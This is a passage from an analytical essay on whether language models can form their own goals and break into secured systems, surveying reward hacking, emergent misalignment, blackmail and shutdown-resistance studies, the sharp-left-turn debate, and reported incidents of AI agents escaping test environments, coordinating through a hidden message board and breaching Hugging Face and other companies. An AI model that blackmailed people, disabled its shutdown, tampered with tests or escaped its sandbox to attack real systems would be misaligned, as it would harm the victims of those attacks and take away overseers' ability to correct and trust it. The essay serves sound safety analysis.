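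Salib's argument has little force for the loop that exists today. Models speed up research at Anthropic because the company tells them to, and the company wants the successor. A model's reluctance would matter only if it refused or sabotaged the work, and the developer could then train it differently or use another model. Reluctance would hold back self-improvement only in an AI that pursues aims nobody gave it and has enough control to act on them.

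## Does forming its own goals require new knowledge?

An AI that refuses to build its successor, as Salib imagines, must already have goals that nobody gave it. The third premise of the inability argument implies that a language model can't form such goals, because doing so would require knowledge that its training did not contain. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and how the model acquires it.

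The psychologist Steven Pinker defines goals broadly in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast debate with the physicist David Deutsch. He says a system has a goal if it works to reduce the difference between the current state and a target state. By this definition, a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal, even though it isn't aware of anything. One way to test for a goal is to block the usual path and see whether the system tries another. If an agent fails to install a program and then tries four other ways until one works, its behaviour is aimed at having the program installed.

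What a model writes about its own wishes is much weaker evidence. In the summer of 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it wrote that it would like to remember past conversations better. They describe the exchange in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but give it little weight because language models will also write that they are hungry.

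Suppose a company has an agent answer customers' complaints, and that its training rewarded it for every complaint it closed. It could come to pursue an aim that neither its developer nor its user gave it in three ways:

- Training instils a proxy, a substitute for what people wanted. The agent closes complaints without solving them.
- The agent derives an instrumental goal, an aim that helps it reach another aim. It can't close a complaint without access to the billing system, so it tries to get hold of a password.
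- The agent revises its aims. After years of learning about the business and about itself, it concludes that something other than complaints matters more.

### When training rewards a substitute

Developers can only reward what they can measure. If a test suite decides whether a program is correct, training makes the model more likely to pass the tests, and tampering with the tests is one way to pass. Suppose that on a hard problem, a model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts and tampers with the tests once in 100. Ten of every 11 passing attempts then involve tampering, so training mostly reinforces tampering. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without the model discovering anything new, as long as the model occasionally tries a trick it already knows.

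In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model texts describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that means success. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent.

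One remedy was to tell the model during training that the tricks were acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and that the instruction broke this association.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without mentioning them. About 20% of the time, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of questions unrelated to programming, whereas the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The effect almost disappeared when the examples were changed so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

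In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside such models and found a pattern of activity that the original model also showed when it read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced bad behaviour, and weakening it suppressed the behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good conduct. The narrow fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out a character that the model had already learned from its training texts.

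The results on insecure code show a change in disposition more than a new goal, because a model can give hostile answers without pursuing one. The attempts at sabotage are closer to pursuing a goal. Reward hacking also occurs when researchers don't set out to produce it. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, for example, models reported their luckiest runs. None of these behaviors required a model to get past any of the four limits. A proxy comes from training, so even a model that never learns anything afterward can have one.

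### Goals derived from other goals

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to improve itself if it can, whatever its aims, which makes self-improvement an instrumental goal. Staying in operation is another, and an agent can derive it in two steps: its task will remain unfinished if someone shuts it down, and it can prevent this by disabling the shutdown. Both steps are common sense found throughout its training texts, and the agent can get any facts about its particular situation from its context window.

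Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model managing emails at a fictional company learned from them that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

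*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, describes a simpler test. Models worked through a few easy maths problems on a computer and were warned that it would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program so that they could continue, even when instructed not to interfere with it. The highest rate for any model was 97% of runs.

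Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This is good evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, but it fits an instrumental goal well, because the models kept the computer running only as long as this seemed to serve the task.

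The blackmail scenario can be criticized as contrived, because the researchers showed the model the executive's secret and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. At the time, they knew of no case of such blackmail in real use. The rates therefore don't predict how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail someone.

Another objection is that the models were playing a role, either because they recognized a test or because they had read many stories about AIs that fight for survival. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. So believing it was in a test did not make it behave worse, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate. The influence of stories is harder to rule out. But if a model copies a villain from its training texts,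 the harmful aim comes from those texts, and the model needs no new knowledge to adopt it. And if the agent had access to a real email account, the executive would receive the threat whether or not the model was playing a role.

Evidence now comes from a real incident as well as from invented scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that they did so mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

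### The sharp left turn

A model that kept learning could also end up with aims that its training neither rewarded nor implied. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in fields far beyond their training, including fields that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects their alignment, the match between their aims and their developers' aims, to fail at that point.

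*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that abilities should carry over to new situations better than aims do. An engineer who wrongly believes that a bridge can carry a lorry will learn otherwise when the bridge collapses, but a saboteur who wanted it to collapse will have no reason to change his aim. A system can therefore discover its false beliefs from the results of its actions in any situation, while its aims are tested only where somebody is checking them.

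Soares and Yudkowsky both illustrate this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than an explicit wish to pass on genes. These drives led to children when people had few options, but then people invented contraception. People can now understand what natural selection favoured, but most don't adopt it as their aim. Byrnes notes that if they did, men would offer their life savings to become sperm donors.

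People themselves created the knowledge that made contraception possible, and with it a situation in which their old drives had new effects. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the system itself causes a difference between the situations in which it learned and those in which it later acts.

Byrnes thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to be a good guide, so he replaces it with an invented designer called Ev. She gives humans a brain that can learn and a set of sensible drives, including a taste for sugar so that they will eat well and a taste for novelty so that they will get to know their surroundings. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and goes away. When she returns today, she finds people eating ice cream and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Some people go further and take medicine to suppress the appetite she designed,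 because they have decided they would rather not have it.

An AI might do the same once it understood itself well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that it would correct whatever it regarded as a flaw, judging by the drives it already had. Even if its developers had managed to give it something like human curiosity, it might replace that with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. More intelligence would not necessarily make it kinder, just as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined only becomes more dangerous.

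### Was evolution a special case?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans advanced so suddenly because evolution had been extremely wasteful. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only the small changes in its species' genes remain. If a brain makes two adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned was enough to make culture about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

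AI developers do not waste their resources in this way, so Pope sees no similar reserve for a model to draw on. To repeat what went wrong in evolution, they would have to build a learning system inside their training process, give it billions of times more computation than the process meant to control it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines in place of hubcaps, which would teach other carmakers only not to use landmines.

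He also denies that people's modern habits are an example of trained values failing in a new environment. A person who loves ice cream learned their tastes in a world with ice cream, not in prehistoric Africa. In machine learning terms, ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs, so we can't infer from the difference between them how one trained model will behave in new circumstances.

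Pope still considers rapid progress possible, through AI that does AI research or AI that improves its own training data. On the first, he lists eight ways of aligning models and eleven recent technical advances, such as more efficient training methods. He expects none of the advances to make any of the alignment methods useless. But people made all of these advances, and most of them changed how efficiently a model learns, not what it learns from.

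He is more worried about models that select or rewrite training data, because a model gets its values mainly from its data. For example, suppose each model writes the training texts for its successor, 10% of the first model's texts flatter the reader, and every model keeps 60% of the flattering texts but 50% of the others. If each successor writes in the proportions it learned, the share of flattering texts reaches 41% after ten generations. This drift doesn't require any model to have a new idea, so it could happen even if every model were frozen after training. Pope thinks such risks are manageable, but he finds the long-term effects of training models on other models' output harder to predict.

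### How closely people supervise the learning

The story of Ev avoids Pope's main objection because it involves neither evolution nor a sudden release of wasted computation. Ev's creations surprise her because she leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes therefore thinks much of the disagreement is about how closely people will supervise an AI as it learns.

The optimists have a good argument for the case where people supervise the AI. People usually know what they want more easily than they know how to achieve it. Byrnes, for instance, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People could therefore give an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and the AI could ask whenever it was unsure. If a team of people and AI systems discovered a new option, the people could say right away whether they wanted to use it.

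Byrnes agrees that this describes how people use current models, but he doubts that it will last. He thinks people remain involved because models cannot yet generate, select and accumulate ideas on their own. Once models can, he expects people will be tempted to let them, since an AI could not run a company without constantly figuring out new things in new fields. Its good behaviour would then depend on whether its goal of being helpful survived repeated changes in its concepts. He leans towards pessimism but does not think failure is certain.

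One reader objected that Ev gave humans only a few crude drives, while language models learn what people value from millions of anecdotes, court cases and works of philosophy. Developers can also correct each generation of models before they build the next. Byrnes replied that experience with today's models can't settle the matter, because the transition he fears has not happened yet. If he is right, it can't confirm his fears either.

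*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum post from September 2025, suggests measuring the "slack" in a training method, which is how much a system can learn before anyone corrects it. A model that chooses its own training data has much more slack than one that gets feedback on every answer. The post proposes training two agents, one with frequent feedback and one with rare feedback, and comparing how well their good behaviour holds up in a new situation. A commenter doubted that this would end the dispute. Evidence of a lot of slack might persuade Pope's side, but finding little would not reassure Soares and Yudkowsky, who also doubt that people can and will deal with whatever slack there is.

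Both sides are discussing a system that can keep learning. The third premise is largely right here, because a model can't be changed by discoveries it can't make. A frozen model can still question its instructions during a conversation, since that takes only reasoning, and it could save a changed aim in a short note if it had somewhere to write one. But it would need to form new concepts and build on them to go as far as Ev's humans did. A limit on open-ended learning would therefore remove the danger of the sharp left turn, but it wouldn't affect proxies or instrumental goals.

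### Deutsch on choosing one's own goals

David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, has a more general reason to deny that current AI systems have goals of their own. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanatory knowledge, an understanding of why things are as they are. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create this knowledge by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. In his view, goals are ideas too, so a thinker invents and improves them in the same way.

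A chess program's goal, by contrast, never changes, and according to Deutsch, every improvement in such programs has come from focusing them more narrowly on moves that lead to that goal. A thinking machine could also learn chess, but it might decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. He concludes that a truly creative system can't be reliably obedient, and that nobody could prove in advance that it would never have a given thought.

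In his debate with Deutsch, Pinker objected that knowledge and goals are separate. He argued that a machine could be free to consider any idea and still have a fixed task, such as finding a cure for a disease. Deutsch asked him to imagine a machine built in 1900 to find better ways of generating electricity. Its builders would not have known that the answer involved uranium, so any limit they placed on its thinking might have ruled out nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine would need unlimited access to ideas, but asked why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to choose between steam, solar energy and other approaches, and that making this choice requires values it can change.

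This answer supports a weaker conclusion than the one Deutsch draws. To choose between steam and solar energy, the machine has to revise its instrumental goals, but it can switch from one approach to the other without changing its final aim of producing more electricity. Deutsch would have to show that progress eventually requires changing the final aim too, and the uranium example does not show this.

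In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, he also said that ChatGPT understood nothing, and added, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong". The proof that Alpöge found with Claude comes close to meeting this condition, though an expert chose the problem and guided the work. It counts against his view that language models can't do original mathematics, but it provides little evidence about their goals.

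Deutsch has accepted a different test for goals. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he regards human thinking as mainly a matter of choosing motivations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it solved it and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis falls short of this standard because Claude did not choose the problem.

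Deutsch also wouldn't be impressed by models that ignore instructions. In Naval's interview, he recounts asking ChatGPT for a picture of Socrates and a young Plato with the build of a wrestler. It drew Plato without a shirt, and further instructions didn't get it to add one. When another interviewer joked that the program was disobedient, Deutsch said, "If only." He had told it to disobey him, and it had tried to comply without understanding what he meant. He would probably say that a model that disables a shutdown program to finish its maths problems is also pursuing a goal it didn't choose.

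Deutsch agrees with Soares that a system able to create knowledge without limit would also develop aims nobody can foresee, but he welcomes this. He argues that such a system would be a person and that forcing it to serve would be slavery, which he considers the most plausible cause of an AI catastrophe. He would give it full rights and bring it up as a member of society. In support, he told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to civilization. But children share most of their drives with the people who raise them, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their supplement that, by default, an AI has none of the machinery behind those drives.

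Even if Deutsch is right that only a creator of explanations can have goals of its own, a system can do harm by pursuing an aim it didn't create. A chess program can't decide to stop trying to win, but it can still beat its opponent. The blackmail scenario would be just as bad for the executive whether the model got its aim from its instructions, a flawed reward or an old science fiction story.

Deutsch thinks that a mind forced into a single purpose becomes worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so a machine that pursued only one goal would get stuck long before it took over the world. That might limit how much damage such a machine could do. But a model could still blackmail someone by email, because it can learn about blackmail from novels and sending an email doesn't require overcoming an unforeseen difficulty.

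## Does breaking into secured systems require new knowledge?

The fourth premise of the inability argument is that a model would have to extend its knowledge to break into a secured system. Whether it would depends on what an intruder needs to know. Suppose a hospital runs its bookings on an old server. Someone who wants to break in could use three kinds of knowledge:

- **General knowledge of security.** Software makers publish fixes for flaws, and many customers install them late. Manuals, textbooks and public lists of flaws explain this, and a model's training data include plenty of them.
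- **Facts about the target.** This hospital never installed last year's fix, and a former employee's password still works. No training text mentions either fact, but an intruder can find out by looking.
- **Weaknesses that nobody knew about.** The booking program has a flaw that its maker has never noticed. Security researchers call this a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

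A model that could never find a zero-day could still enter the hospital's server through the old flaw or with the old password. To prevent that, its developer would have to stop it from gathering and using facts about the target, which would also make it useless for ordinary work. An agent that repairs the booking program has to find out which version the hospital runs, try a change and read the error message. A model that couldn't use facts it had just gathered couldn't do this or answer questions about a document.

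The information limit would keep a model from learning facts about its target, but tools remove that limit. Whether the model can find a zero-day depends mostly on the reasoning limit. A program's code determines whether it has a flaw, just as the rules of Go determine the best move, so someone who has the code needs to work out what follows from it. They can also reliably check whether they have found a flaw, since an attack on a test copy of the program either works or fails.

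A defender of the premise could reply that a system with old flaws and exposed passwords isn't really secured. If "secured" means free of every known weakness, an intruder needs new knowledge by definition, but the premise then applies only to systems that meet this standard.

### How real breaches begin

Few organizations seem to meet it. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The organizations that the telecoms company Verizon surveyed had fully fixed only 26% of them, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The survey is part of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which this year covers more than 22,000 cases from November 2024 to October 2025.

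Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, making it the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Stolen credentials, such as passwords, were the first step in 13% of breaches, as TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* reports. Passwork, a software vendor, cites the same study as finding that attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

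Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found similar figures in its 2025 investigations. According to SecurityWeek, 32% of the intrusions began with an exploit, 11% with phishing, 10% with an earlier compromise and 9% with stolen credentials.

These figures do not show how many of the exploited flaws were new. The law firm Mintz, in *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), describes Verizon's 31% as known flaws, but some were probably unknown when attackers first used them. Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a fix comes out (Positive Technologies, *M‑Trends 2026 report*, 2026). A few very early attacks could produce that average even if most of the flaws were already public. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is still seven days before the fix.

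Even if every exploited flaw had been a zero-day, more than two thirds of the breaches in each study would still have begun in some other way. Once someone has found a zero-day, an attacker can also use it on a thousand victims without discovering anything more.

Both studies cover 2025, before the strongest current models existed, and mostly describe human attackers. They are much stronger evidence about what an intrusion requires than about what AI can do. In Google's *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant writes that the "vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures" and that it does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

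### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that these steps would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, AISI reported. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the control of industrial equipment. It did so in 3 of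 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, luck may explain part of the rise from 3 to 6, but the rise would not require a large improvement. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish in 30% of attempts. At 98.4% per step, it would finish in 60%. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out, from AISI's results, that Mythos Preview stood out on the network but was only about as good as its rivals on many isolated tasks. Small differences per step, compounded over many steps, may also explain that contrast.

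AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The test shows that a model can learn to navigate an unfamiliar network, which is the second kind of knowledge. On the third kind, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding flaws people had overlooked. Anthropic was describing its own product, but three months later an accident at OpenAI provided evidence that other companies could check.

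### Break-ins without a new weakness

The accident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations, three in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to basic techniques and ordinary weaknesses such as weak passwords. Claude did not find or use any complex vulnerability.

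Two cases from the autumn of 2026 happened outside AI companies' tests. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that ARTEX, an AI tool a security researcher was testing, left its test environment and entered the systems of the technology company WorkOS. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that an attacker used an agent to attack a European telecommunications provider for more than two weeks.

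| Model or tool | What it reached | Weaknesses | What people had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Basic ones | An attack on a fictional company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its harmful software, and more systems at a security company | Misplaced trust in public software | An attack on a fictional company |
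| Internal Anthropic model | One company's internet application | Basic, well-known ones | An attack on a fictional target |
| ARTEX | WorkOS customers' contact details and parts of sales and support conversations | An old application left exposed, and an easily guessed identifier | A test in a closed environment |
| Agent running on DeepSeek Flash | The telecom provider's internal networks, and by its own account billing and patient records | Published flaws and default passwords | The attack itself |

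One of the flaws in the telecom case had been publicly listed since 2013. The operator mostly sent short messages such as "Go on", and when security software blocked the agent, the agent changed its approach without being told to. The security company that discovered the attack relied on the agent's own records, and it is unclear whether the company checked them with the victims. The agent may therefore have exaggerated what it accessed.

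As far as the published accounts show, none of these intrusions depended on a previously unknown software flaw. The targets were real companies, and several did not notice. The two organizations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not detected Claude's activity. WorkOS discovered its breach after five days, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system. By then, ARTEX had finished downloading the data.

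### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's accident involved all three kinds of knowledge. In July 2026, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents worked in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

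OpenAI later found that the set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to be able to communicate found a way to leave messages for each other on a server meant for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had AI models read most of the very long records, so their counts are approximate.

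The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to find clues about the program that would score them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the break-in led to "no improvement on evaluation score".

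Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the intruder altered the company's public models or datasets.

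The agents used both old and new weaknesses. They needed a zero-day to get out of OpenAI's closed environment. At Hugging Face, they started with digital keys, which work like passwords, that users had accidentally left in public view. They then used at least two zero-days in Hugging Face's own systems. Later, on OpenAI's network, they used a flaw that was already public and adapted an existing attack program to it.

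The maker of the software that was meant to contain the agents helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws in it and test the repairs. So the company that sells the models is no longer the only source for the claim that they can find unknown weaknesses. The fourth premise fails even under the narrow definition of "secured", because the agents found new weaknesses when the known ones were not enough.

OpenAI calls the attack a case of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents had been told to break into only the software in their tasks. Many recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds but joined the attack anyway, partly to help the other agents. Getting the scorer's details was an instrumental goal.

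### Many steps or new ideas?

Most of the attack was routine work. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions and described the intrusion as "thousands of small, automated decisions". Elastic, which sells software for detecting such attacks, said that the attack followed a familiar path and that its existing rules cover the behaviour involved.

Persistence mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, and that agents rarely gave up on a task. Running many agents also helps. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way through by itself, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will succeed. With a message board, the others can then use what it found.

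The board also let the agents get around the limit on learning. Their weights did not change during the test, and many runs ended before the attack was over, but later agents could build on the messages left behind. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. The agents did the three things that Byrnes considers necessary for open-ended learning: they generated ideas, tested them against real systems and accumulated the results, at least for a few days and within one field.

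The zero-days are the best evidence that the agents had new ideas. The agents discovered facts that, as far as anyone knows, no person had known, and OpenAI describes one sequence of actions as "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools in unexpected ways". But the flaws were of types that security researchers have known for years. As with the Erdős problem, the model combined familiar elements in a way that people had overlooked. If that doesn't count as forming a new concept, this intrusion is evidence that breaking into a company doesn't require new concepts.

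The agents often showed poor judgment. They spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, interfered with each other's work, and had found no general way to fool the scorer by July 13. Poor judgment also holds models back in AI research, where trusting a wrong result wastes the project. It protects the victim of a break-in less than one might expect, because an intruder who tries a wrong password can try another if nobody is watching.

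Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts.

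### How far the misconfiguration defence goes

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, and it mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional company in the test had the same name as a real website.

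This explains how the attacks began better than it explains how they continued. Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. Only the newest of the three models stopped after concluding that its target was real. As Anthropic also says, three separate accidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

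The first review was incomplete too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same misconfiguration. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

OpenAI can use this defence only in part. It had given its agents tasks that may have been impossible and a shared server that let them reach each other, but it had meant to cut them off from the internet, and they broke through that barrier. OpenAI points out instead that the models ran without their usual safeguards. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. But if one run in ten had led to an attack before, a 100-fold reduction would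 still leave 1,000 attacks in a million runs.

The fourth premise is about whether a model could attack a real company, while both defences address only whether it would do so when nobody wants it to. A misconfigured test may excuse Claude for believing that a database was fictional, but Claude still got into a real one. Whoever directed the attack on the telecom provider wanted the break-in, so it didn't require a misconfigured test or an agent with its own aims. The agent already knew enough to carry it out.

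## Would limiting a model on purpose prevent these outcomes?

The limits that OpenAI's models had in July 2026 did not stop them from breaking into Hugging Face, but nobody had designed those limits to prevent anything. A developer could try to prevent such outcomes by limiting what a model may learn, think about or change.

### An AI that leaves part of the world alone

Several early proposals come from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that people build entirely from algorithms they understand. It is powerful because it runs on a huge computing cluster, and it does not rewrite itself. People constantly monitor its processes and the problems it works on. The design should prevent runaway self-improvement and make other dangers easier to handle, because the program stays the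 same after people have studied it.

Arbital warns that intending to build such an AI is not enough. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators. An AI that can't modify itself might also build what it lacks from whatever is available. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they made themselves a message board.

Competition is another difficulty, because a developer who gives up the gains from self-improvement may fall behind one who doesn't. Arbital leaves open how large those gains are. A commenter on the article also sees no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that design AI. Current practice supports this objection, since Claude helps Anthropic build its successors without changing its own weights. A ban on self-modification alone would still allow this.

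LessWrong's *Epistemic exclusion* considers an AI that does not model some chosen part of reality, or models it only crudely, perhaps to stop it from studying people too closely. This is difficult because most facts depend on other facts. If an AI must predict everything in a house except the contents of the basement, it still has to predict the electricity bill, which depends partly on whether there is a freezer down there. An AI that predicts the bill well will in effect develop a model of the basement. Similarly, an AI that must never learn whether 333 is prime can't be allowed to multiply 3 by 111. The article adds that a rough exclusion might be good enough for most practical purposes.

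Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI deliberately limited to modeling minds in a few simple, approved ways. It is a "genie" in that it carries out limited tasks for its user, and it would still understand materials and machines. The limit should make it bad at manipulating its programmers and somewhat worse at improving itself. It also shouldn't simulate anyone in so much detail that the simulation might itself be conscious.

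To limit how an AI models people, designers would need to detect every time it does so, including when it models something that people partly influence, such as a traffic jam. If a new case came up every second and each needed a person's approval, people would have to make 86,400 decisions a day. In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness. He also thought that an AI safe only until it starts thinking about people must have a deeper fault, which would cause trouble in some other way.

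Language models are almost the opposite of a behaviorist genie, because their pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write. Developers can still try to keep them from learning a narrower subject.

### Removing a subject from the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build language models that know little about the biology relevant to weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A program searched the training texts for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". In the stricter version, it removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of these documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training.

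The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

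Unlearning, one such safeguard, trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject, for instance by pushing its internal activity on that subject towards a random pattern. The knowledge often seems to remain in the model, because a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can usually bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid a related method that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models, which had never learned the subject.

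Later studies improved on simple filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computation only about 30-fold. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but showed no measurable loss in more distant subjects.

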